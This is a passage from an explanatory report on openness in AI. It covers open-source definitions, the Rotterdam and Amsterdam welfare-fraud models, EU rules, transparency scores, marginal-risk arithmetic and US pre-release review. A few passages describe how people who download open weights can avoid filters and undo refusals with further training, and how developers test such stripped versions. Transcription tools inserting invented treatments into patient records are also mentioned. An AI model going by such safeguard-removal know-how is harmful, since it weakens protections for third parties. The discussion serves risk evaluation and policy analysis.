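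Developers who disclose their training data also expose themselves to complaints. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* says there are reasons to believe that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic trained on the same questionable material found in two public collections, the Pile and Ai2's Dolma. The use of that material would be much harder to prove against the companies, because they don't publish their data.

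The OSI has the better argument about modification, since people often fine-tune open-weight models without seeing the original training data. But its definition also includes the freedom to study a system, and the critics have a stronger case there. Researchers can't determine from a description of the training data whether the data included a particular test question or false claim.

Other critics object to having a single pass mark. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, complained of a "one size fits all" approach and wanted a spectrum instead. Matt White and colleagues proposed something like a spectrum in 2024, the Model Openness Framework, which has three classes. Class III (Open Model), the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation of the model and its data.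 Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I (Open Science) adds the training datasets and intermediate versions of the weights. According to Smith and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 received a Class III grade in January 2025.

The top class therefore has stricter data requirements than the OSI, while the bottom class requires much less than the OSI does. A buyer who wants to know whether outsiders could trace a model's faults will learn more from its class than from the label "open".

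### What the Rotterdam files made testable

The dispute about data is easier to judge when outsiders have received a system's components one at a time, as happened in the Dutch city of Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Each year the model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an examination of the model in March 2023.

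Getting the files took nearly two years. Lighthouse Reports (2023) says that it and its partners made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and that Rotterdam was the only city to provide this level of access. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, an article in The Markup (Feathers, 2023), also describes how hard it is to get such information.

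According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city first sent the reporters the training code, a list of variables, performance reports and an internal handbook. This material already showed that the model used 315 variables. About 20 concerned language, and some recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, including comments on people's appearance. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. The code also included a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The script might have reassured someone reading the code, but the handbook never mentioned it, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

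The reporters still couldn't say how the model scored any particular person. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to a recipient, with later trees correcting the errors of earlier ones. For example, the effect of having children depended on the person's other characteristics, so nobody could read it from a list of coefficients, as they could with Cnaf's model. The reporters needed the trained model file, which the city eventually handed over. They could then enter the details of any real or imaginary person and get a score.

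The reporters also needed realistic profiles of people to enter. Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and instead sent histograms, charts showing how many people had each value of each variable. But the file that displayed the charts also contained the actual records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the records. The reporters had decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

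With the model and the data, the reporters ran two kinds of test. In both they treated the top 10% of scores as high risk, as Rotterdam's own code did. The simpler test asked whether two groups were equally likely to be in that top 10%:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

If the two sides differ, gender may not be the reason, because women may also be younger or have more children. The reporters therefore made two copies of the whole dataset, changed everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, and left all the other variables alone. Any difference between the copies had to come from gender. They did the same for other characteristics and for combinations of them, and some of the gaps were large:

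| Copy of the data in which everyone was… | Compared with a copy in which everyone was… | How much likelier to be high risk |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | A man | 1.25 times |
| Poor at Dutch | Good at Dutch | 2.2 times |
| A mother with money problems | A man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| A migrant mother | A single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

The result for language is especially serious because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. The results for parenthood show why the reporters needed both tests. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other traits that parents tend to share.

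The training data also revealed a likely source of error. Age was by far the most important variable, and the model gave young people higher scores, but it had learned this pattern from only 52 people under 27. A representative sample as large as the training set would have included about 880.

Even so, the reporters couldn't show that the model was wrong about any group more often than about others, because the city withheld the labels recording which people in the training data had broken the rules, again for privacy reasons. If young recipients do break the rules more often, a model that works well will give them higher scores.

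Rotterdam's histograms resemble the OSI's "data information" because they described the data without releasing them. A histogram of ages would have been enough to reveal the shortage of young people, but not to show which characteristics occur together in real people, which the reporters needed for realistic tests. The reporters also made a synthetic dataset of imaginary people who resembled the real ones. It mostly gave similar results, but in the simple comparison of men and women, men were slightly more likely to be rated high risk, the opposite of the result from the real data. An agency that can't share personal records could publish synthetic ones, but an auditor would need a way to tell when they mislead.

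The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. The reporters' work showed the public the size of a problem that officials already knew about.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also requires only a description of the training data. Since August 2025, organisations that put new general-purpose AI models on the EU market have had to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content.

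The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it, and the licence must let people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the model. These conditions don't cover training data or training code, so an open-weight model can be open source under the Act but fail the OSI's definition.

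The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for open-source models. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must name the main public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed, synthetic or users' data, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

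A newspaper can use a developer's training data summary to find out whether the developer scraped its website heavily. A novelist probably can't use it to check for a particular book, because the template for these summaries doesn't ask for individual works. A researcher investigating how a model behaves can't use it to trace a false answer or look for test questions that leaked into the training data.

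Open weights still let anyone, including regulators, test a model without asking the developer. CNIL notes that under the Act, authorities can get access to test a model only when the developer's documents prove insufficient.

### What companies disclose in practice

Before these rules took effect, companies mostly decided for themselves what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, scores each company by how many of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored 40.69 on average. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14.

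The average had been 58 in 2024. It fell partly because some companies stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did badly.

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as size, languages and subject matter, earning only 15% of the available points. Eight of the 13 companies earned none. Twelve published test results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

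The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that openness tends to accompany transparency but doesn't guarantee it. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight others. But among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Only IBM released code that lets others both train and run its model. Writer, which doesn't release its weights, came second overall.

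The scores partly measure how much effort companies put into responding to the index. After seeing their first results, companies sent clarifications and corrections that raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The researchers also award some points to a company that explains why it can't disclose something, for example because of a contract, so a perfect score wouldn't mean that everything was public. The index covers only companies, so it doesn't score Ai2.

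One of the researchers' experiments suggests that published information can be hard to find. Six companies didn't submit reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and also had an AI agent search for it. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators. It also returned some irrelevant material, and people had to check its work. Customers and journalists would probably miss more than the researchers did.

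### When a complete release fails its audience

An index or a grade can measure how much a developer has published, but not whether anyone is better off for it. Paris and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They collected the abstracts of 224,123 academic articles with "open" or "openness" in the title, on subjects from open surgery to open trade, and used software to sort them by topic. They then picked out 98 concepts of openness and compared how scholars defined them.

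Some of the definitions described *properties* of the open thing, such as having interchangeable parts. Others described *afforded actions*, the things openness lets people do, such as inspecting or modifying something. The rest described *desired effects*, such as transparency or democratisation. In AI, having downloadable weights is a property, fine-tuning the model is an afforded action, and depending less on a large company is a desired effect. The OSI defines openness by the actions it allows, while the Model Openness Framework mostly checks properties.

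DeepSeek-R1's licence lets anyone modify the model, but most people don't have the computers to do so. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) calls such cases "failures of openness". The paper borrows ideas from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a feature of a whole system, including its users and institutions, rather than of its separate parts. For example, a car's brakes and its self-driving software may each work as designed but still cause a crash together.

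Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a dialect spoken by a minority community. It publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share them. It hopes that local developers, teachers and public bodies will adapt the model and gain more control over the technology they use. The release would do well on any checklist, but it could still fail in several ways, which Paris and Rismani use to illustrate five lessons:

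1. Assess openness for the intended audience and in the place where people will use the system. The speakers may not have the money or technical skills to adapt the model.
2. Look at how technology, people and institutions constrain one another, instead of looking for a single cause. Even speakers with money and skills may face restrictive rules on digital infrastructure, or find that other AI developers never discuss anything in their dialect.
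3. Check that developers and users mean the same thing by openness. Speakers who hear that the model is "open source" may not realise that they can download and change it.
4. Consider other organisations' control over the components from the start. If an outside body owns the training data, it may keep later versions private, and the speakers may be unable to have their own material removed.
5. Keep assessing openness after the release. A local institution may adapt the model successfully and then find that it can't maintain it without the original organisation's constant help.

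Because the scenario is fictional, it shows that a complete release could fail in these ways, not how often that happens. The lessons are also harder to apply than a checklist. A regulator can check in an afternoon whether a dataset is available, but finding out whether a community has gained any autonomy would take much longer. Some obstacles, such as the price of computer chips, also can't reasonably be blamed on the developer. The lessons work better as questions for a developer to ask before a release than as a definition of openness. The dialect organisation, for example, could translate its documentation, agree with the owner of the data on how speakers can withdraw their texts, and budget for several years of support.

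Rotterdam is an example of the first lesson. Skilled reporters with two years to work made good use of the model file. Welfare recipients had a more basic problem that publishing the file wouldn't have solved. Government-backed auditors had found that recipients couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Money and maintenance are easier to provide than information about who was flagged. Tan and colleagues want governments, universities and other public institutions to host open models, maintain them and pay for the computing. In the dialect scenario, a national library or university could run the model for the speakers and keep it up to date. The speakers would then depend on that institution instead of a company, so they would need some say in how it ran the model.

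## Evaluating risk when a model is developed and released openly

An organisation that releases a model for a minority dialect can translate the documentation or pay for support later, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. It therefore needs a **risk evaluation** before release. This means testing and analysing the harm a system could do, to help decide whether and how to build, release or deploy it.

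**Open development** means publishing plans, data, intermediate versions, tests and decisions while the work is under way. It can improve a risk evaluation because outsiders can check the developer's tests and add their own. But if the developer publishes the weights before testing them, the evaluation comes too late to inform the decision to release them.

### What a developer can publish at each stage

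A project can start by publishing what the model is for and what data it will use. Critics can then object while changes are still easy to make, as they could when Amsterdam planned a welfare screening model. Ai2 gave a detailed account of how it filtered and mixed the data for Olmo 3, but only when it released the finished model, which was too late for outsiders to influence those choices. Apertus, a fully open model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, did slightly better because its developers announced its purpose in July 2025, about two months before the release, though most of the work was over by then. They also adopted a data rule that outsiders can check. If a website's owner had told AI crawlers to stay away, the developers removed that site's pages, even from copies made before the owner objected.

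During training, the developer can test intermediate versions of a model to find out when a problem appears. Suppose a model starts giving usable answers to dangerous questions after the developer adds a batch of scientific papers. Testing only the finished model would reveal the problem but not its source. If the developer compares the versions from before and after the addition, it can identify the papers as the likely cause and may need to repeat only that part of the training. Ai2's technical report on Olmo 3 describes training small models to compare possible mixtures of data, mostly to make the model more capable. Researchers can now use the versions that Ai2 saved during training to study how a risk develops, but they could not use them at the time to argue for stopping the training.

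Ai2 published the evaluation code and results for Olmo 3, including safety scores, which mainly reflect how often the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it. Outsiders can add tests, for instance in a language that Ai2 did not cover. Such tests are scarce, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety that Columbia University and Mozilla held in San Francisco in November 2024. A developer may have good reasons to withhold a few things. Test questions lose their value once they leak into the training data of later models, and a detailed account of an unfixed weakness may help an attacker more than anyone else.

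Developers should keep a separate record of their decision to release a model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the fullest advice, adapting general risk-management standards to large models. It recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk and make a go/no-go decision before each major stage or investment. They should also document the safeguards they considered and the reasons for their choices, and publish much of this. They can leave details of security weaknesses out of the public version, especially if auditors can see them.

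A limit is most useful if the developer sets it before seeing the results, because a team that has spent millions on a model will be tempted to accept whatever score the model gets. Ai2's documentation warns that users can easily get Olmo to produce harmful content, but Ai2 does not appear to have published a limit that would have stopped the release, or explained why the test results justified going ahead. The fairly obvious explanation is that Olmo 3 is small and other developers had already released stronger models, but readers have to work that out themselves.

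After release, the developer can collect reports of failures. François and colleagues mention speech-to-text tools that doctors use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that the tools had inserted racial commentary, violent language and imaginary treatments into patients' records. Laboratory tests can easily miss this kind of failure, because it depends on how people talk in real clinics.

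A company that hosts a model can look for such failures in its own logs, but the developer of a downloaded model doesn't receive logs from the people who run it. A US House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Developers of open models therefore depend on users to report failures. The Apertus team gives addresses for privacy and copyright complaints. It also offers a file that operators can use to filter personal data out of the model's answers, and advises them to download the file again every six months. Ai2 takes technical questions about Olmo but does not appear to keep a public log of incidents.

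Ai2 documented the middle of the process very well, but the beginning and end much less. This is probably common among fully open projects, because their main aim is to let other researchers reproduce and build on the work, and those researchers have little need for records of how the release was approved.

### Why evaluation has to come before the weights

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter and monitor its use, and suspend accounts that break its rules. People who download a model can avoid the filters and monitoring, and they can often undo the refusals with some further training.

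A high refusal rate shows how the model responds to people who haven't modified it. To learn what a determined person could do with the weights, the developer has to test a version that no longer refuses. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then tested it. The trained model remained below the company's threshold for high risk and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. OpenAI considered these findings when deciding to publish the weights.

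Mistakes are also harder to correct. Suppose someone discovers a week after launch that a model gives unusually good help with a certain kind of fraud. A company that hosts the model can change it for every user that evening. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and honest users may switch to it, but a fraudster will keep the old one.

Not every open release is dangerous. Much of what a new model can help people do was already possible with a search engine or an earlier model, so the evaluation needs to measure what the release adds.

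### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

**Marginal risk** is the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already allow. For a given kind of misuse, a simple version is:

marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the share that succeed, and h is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the release, and 0 stands for the baseline world without it.

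Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to break into the computers of small businesses, that each success costs the victim €10,000, and that 12% of attempts would succeed with the help of a new open-weight model. (All these numbers are invented.) If the number of attempts stays the same, the answer depends entirely on the baseline:

| What attackers are assumed to use otherwise | Success rate without the release | Extra break-ins a year | Extra harm |
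|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 5% | 70 | €700,000 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 9% | 30 | €300,000 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 10% | 20 | €200,000 |
| An equally capable open-weight model | 12% | 0 | €0 |

A critic of the release can choose the top row and the developer the bottom one, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. The best choice is usually whatever attackers would have used, but that can be hard to find out.

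The number of attempts may also change. If the model is so easy to use that attempts rise to 1,500, the release leads to 1,500 × 12% − 1,000 × 10% = 80 more break-ins than the best existing open-weight model would, instead of 20. If a competitor would have released an equally good model five months later, only the first five months of extra harm are due to this release, which is about 8 break-ins at the original 1,000 attempts.

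The result can even be negative, because businesses could use the same model to find and repair their own weak points. If their repairs cut the attackers' success rate to 9%, there would be 10 fewer break-ins than with the best existing open-weight model.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide the total increase in risk. Suppose five developers, one after another, release models that each raise the success rate by two percentage points, starting from 10%. Each can truthfully report only 20 extra break-ins a year, but together they have added 100. A regulator could track the total by comparing each model with a fixed baseline from an earlier year as well as with the current one.

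Real tests face the same difficulty. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test measured how often models could turn a software flaw they were given into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

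Much better hacking tools than Kimi K3 already existed, but the best American models were closed, and their owners could refuse requests and suspend accounts. For an attacker whom those companies would turn away, the relevant comparison is between Kimi K3 and other models that anyone can download. The gap between 32.2% and 76.2% therefore doesn't show whether Kimi K3 added risk.

Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated computer networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither could complete the institute's hardest network. In July the institute had estimated that the best open-weight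 models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Developers who argue that attackers will soon have an equally good model anyway therefore have some evidence, but their argument only works if somebody else would have released one.

### Staged release and restricted access

A developer that is unsure about a model's risks can use a **staged release**, widening access step by step, perhaps from its own testers to selected partners, then to the public through a hosted service, and finally to anyone who wants to download the weights. Until the last step, it can still change or withdraw the model. OpenAI used an early version of this approach for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four models of increasing size over nine months and watching for misuse between releases.

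Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who intend to publish a model's weights begin with a hosted or otherwise restricted release. Developers should make the weights downloadable only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and they are confident that they can manage the risks. The most capable models should have the longest wait, since their dangerous abilities may take the longest to discover.

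Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July. The ten-day gap was evidently long enough for a preliminary test of one kind of risk, but not to learn much about how people would use or misuse the model. Moonshot had also announced its timetable before the results came out, and a delay is a safeguard only if a bad result could extend it.

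**Restricted research access** gives selected outsiders more access than ordinary customers have, but doesn't let them take a copy of the model. They might run experiments on the weights on the developer's own computers, or study a version without its usual filters. This allows research that isn't possible through a hosted service, such as examining what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. The developer keeps control of the weights, but it also chooses the researchers and can end their access, so critics may find it harder to get access.

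### Does openness make models safer?

Defenders of openness often start from the long debate about secrecy in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why his principle prevailed and what people who work on AI could learn from it.

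Secrecy helps in a narrow sense, because if two systems are equally well built, the one that attackers know less about is harder to attack. But designers who rely on secrecy become overconfident. Criminals can still find a hidden flaw, while honest researchers who don't know about it can't help repair it. Publishing the flaw also teaches other designers what to avoid. Over the years, the security community has come to invite attacks on its own systems, act on the findings and share them widely.

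François and colleagues make the same case for AI models. The meeting grew out of an October 2023 open letter, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. The participants argue that open models let independent researchers look for problems, let many organisations develop their own remedies, and let communities apply their own ideas of what is harmful. One of their examples is Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google DeepMind published for breaking down the internal activity of its open-weight Gemma 2 models into parts people can interpret. Researchers can't do this kind of work on a model if they can only send it questions.

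They also point out that a business running its own copy keeps control of its safety tools and avoids unexpected updates. A hospital, for example, could test a model on its own patients' records without sending them anywhere. On misuse, they quote the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reports a consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers often get the tools anyway.

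The comparison with security is good, but it fails for model weights in two ways. First, a cipher's design can be public because its users keep a short secret key, which they can change if somebody steals it. An open-weight model has no key, so anyone who downloads it has everything needed to use it. Second, security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the developer and wait for a fix before publishing, which works because the people at risk want to install the fix. With a dangerous model, the people at risk are often third parties, and the attacker is the one who would have to install the fix.

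Hall and colleagues don't claim that their principles require disclosing every detail. They write about transparency in general, and their arguments apply most strongly to a developer's methods, tests and known faults. Public scrutiny also helps only if people examine what is released and someone acts on what they find, as Heartbleed showed. The Columbia participants also acknowledge practical problems. Most closed models come with some safety filters built into the service, while people who build on open models must assemble their own from tools that often duplicate one another or don't work together.

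Barrett and colleagues accept that wide outside review is valuable, but argue that developers can get many of the benefits of open release without making weights downloadable. A developer could publish its evaluation code and results, describe its training data, pay outsiders to attack the model and give researchers restricted access. In their view, publishing the weights adds a permanent risk, whereas a developer that withheld them could still act if the model turned out to be dangerous.

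Developers can publish evaluation results and good documentation without making a model's weights downloadable, and some of the most closed companies could publish far more of both now. But downloadable weights let a hospital run a model on its own computers and keep sensitive records in-house. They also make researchers more independent, because they can study the model without the developer's permission.

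The weight these losses deserve depends on the model. Keeping Olmo 3 closed would have deprived researchers of a great deal while barely hindering attackers, who could already download stronger models. The Berkeley argument is stronger for a model that would give attackers something new, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back a released one. A careful estimate of marginal risk is therefore more useful than a general position for or against openness.

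### How the United States reviews models before release

American policy has so far concentrated on closed models, even though open releases are the ones that cannot be revoked. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. It ruled out using that part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported.

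Voluntary review can still affect a release. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, in effect a staged release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a launch.

The White House finished the framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about it in meetings with officials. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model, under tight security and with detailed logs of who uses it. Open models are exempt,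 and the framework includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

Supporters of the exemption say open and closed models need different treatment. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that a single procedure for both would create "paperwork without producing equal protection". Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's favor, and that "China doesn't care about that."

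This explains why the framework would achieve little with Moonshot, but not why it should exempt American developers of open-weight models, who have the same reasons as OpenAI to stay on good terms with Washington. If anything, a review before release is more important for them, because nobody can recall their models afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported another view, that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by sparing them some regulation.

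Commercial support for open-weight AI extends to companies whose own models are mostly closed. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in July, and Google and OpenAI joined them although most of their own models are closed. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia then launched an alliance that calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", which implies that their marginal risk may be negative.

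The exemption may not have lasted. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to do so. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued several government bodies to obtain the framework, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

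Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might also help hackers. But a rule about which kinds of model need a review can be published without revealing the tests. That rule would be useful to a small company that wants to release an open-weight model, or to a member of Congress who wants to know whether anyone has checked it.

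### What audits add when a model stays closed

The public depends on the developer's own account of a closed model unless an independent party can test it. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, recommends that the government encourage independent or government audits of powerful models and, where it has the authority, require them.

An auditor can check the developer's claims and also get information that customers can't. François and colleagues note that some standard measures of how well a model detects harmful content require the probability it assigns to each answer, but hosted services often return only the answer. Suppose a safety filter rates each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A customer who sends 10,000 test messages, 100 of them harmful, might find that the filter catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks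 50 harmless ones. An auditor who can see the ratings might also find that lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch 95 but wrongly block 400, which shows the trade-off the company made by choosing 0.5.

Auditors need enough time and access, and the freedom to publish what they find even if the company dislikes it. They should also record exactly which version they tested, for example by publishing a fingerprint of the weights. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can then check that it is the tested version. If the model is closed, the fingerprint doesn't prove that the company is still running that version, so the auditors would have to return to check.

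The public doesn't necessarily learn much from government audits either. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out the following month, but it gave the American models' results without naming the models. The UK institute, by contrast, has published evaluations of the hacking abilities of named closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

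Such results are useful even to people who will never use the closed models. The NTIA considers the abilities of closed models a good indication of what open-weight models will later be able to do. If open-weight models still trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a public audit of a new closed model gives banks, hospitals and software companies about that long to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit before anyone can download one that does the same.

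## Amsterdam's attempt to build a welfare screening model in the open

A public body that builds a model for its own use can publish its plans, hear objections and run tests before the model affects anyone. Amsterdam tried to do this with Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for deciding which welfare applications needed a closer look. The city began designing it in 2019 and abandoned it in November 2023, after a pilot on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. MIT Technology Review's article, also published by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), recounts the project through interviews, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical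 analysis.

### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home without warning. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told reporters that in those cases the city has "wrongly harassed people".

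Smart Check would replace only the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants while finding errors in a higher share of them. It projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare must repay it. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared more about preventing those debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

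### The model and its training data

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form calculates a separate contribution for each fact about an applicant and adds the contributions up. Cnaf's model does something similar, but with one coefficient per fact. An explainable boosting machine can use a curve instead, so a second past address might barely change the score while a fifth raises it a lot. Officials can still see how much each fact contributed to a person's score, which they couldn't easily do with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

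Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid indirect clues to them, such as postcodes, which can suggest a person's ethnic background. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Unlike Cnaf's random sample, these were cases that caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. The city also admitted that "investigation-worthy", the label the model was meant to predict, was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although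 caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### What welfare recipients said

In autumn 2021, before the first full test, the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), describes the council's input as valuable. But after two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

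According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three objections. It considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. It thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find irregularities when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The team responded to the first objection by removing age and some other variables. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". His explanation seems unfair to the second objection, which weighs the intrusion on everyone against the number of cases found. The city could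 have answered that Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, but that would not have settled how much intrusion was acceptable.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the people with the most to lose from a false accusation rejected it.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

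Before testing for bias, the city had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports compares four possible measures, using the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many people in the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | How many of those flagged did not need investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
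| False positive share | How many people in the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | How many of those who did not need investigation does the model flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was more likely to be wrong about those who were Dutch.

For Smart Check, the city rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. It chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It had reasoned similarly about an earlier model for finding illegal holiday rentals. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the data scientists compared that model's errors between groups because investigations are a burden and should happen only when necessary.

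The false positive share is also practical, because a city can calculate it by re-examining only the applications that the model flagged. But equalizing it can still leave non-Dutch people with good applications more likely to face an investigator than Dutch people with good applications. The figures in the table imply that officials considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. If the city had reduced the false positive share to 14% in both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged 140 of every 1,000 applicants in each. That would be 26% of the 530 Dutch applicants who did not need investigation, and 35% of the roughly 400 non-Dutch applicants who did not.

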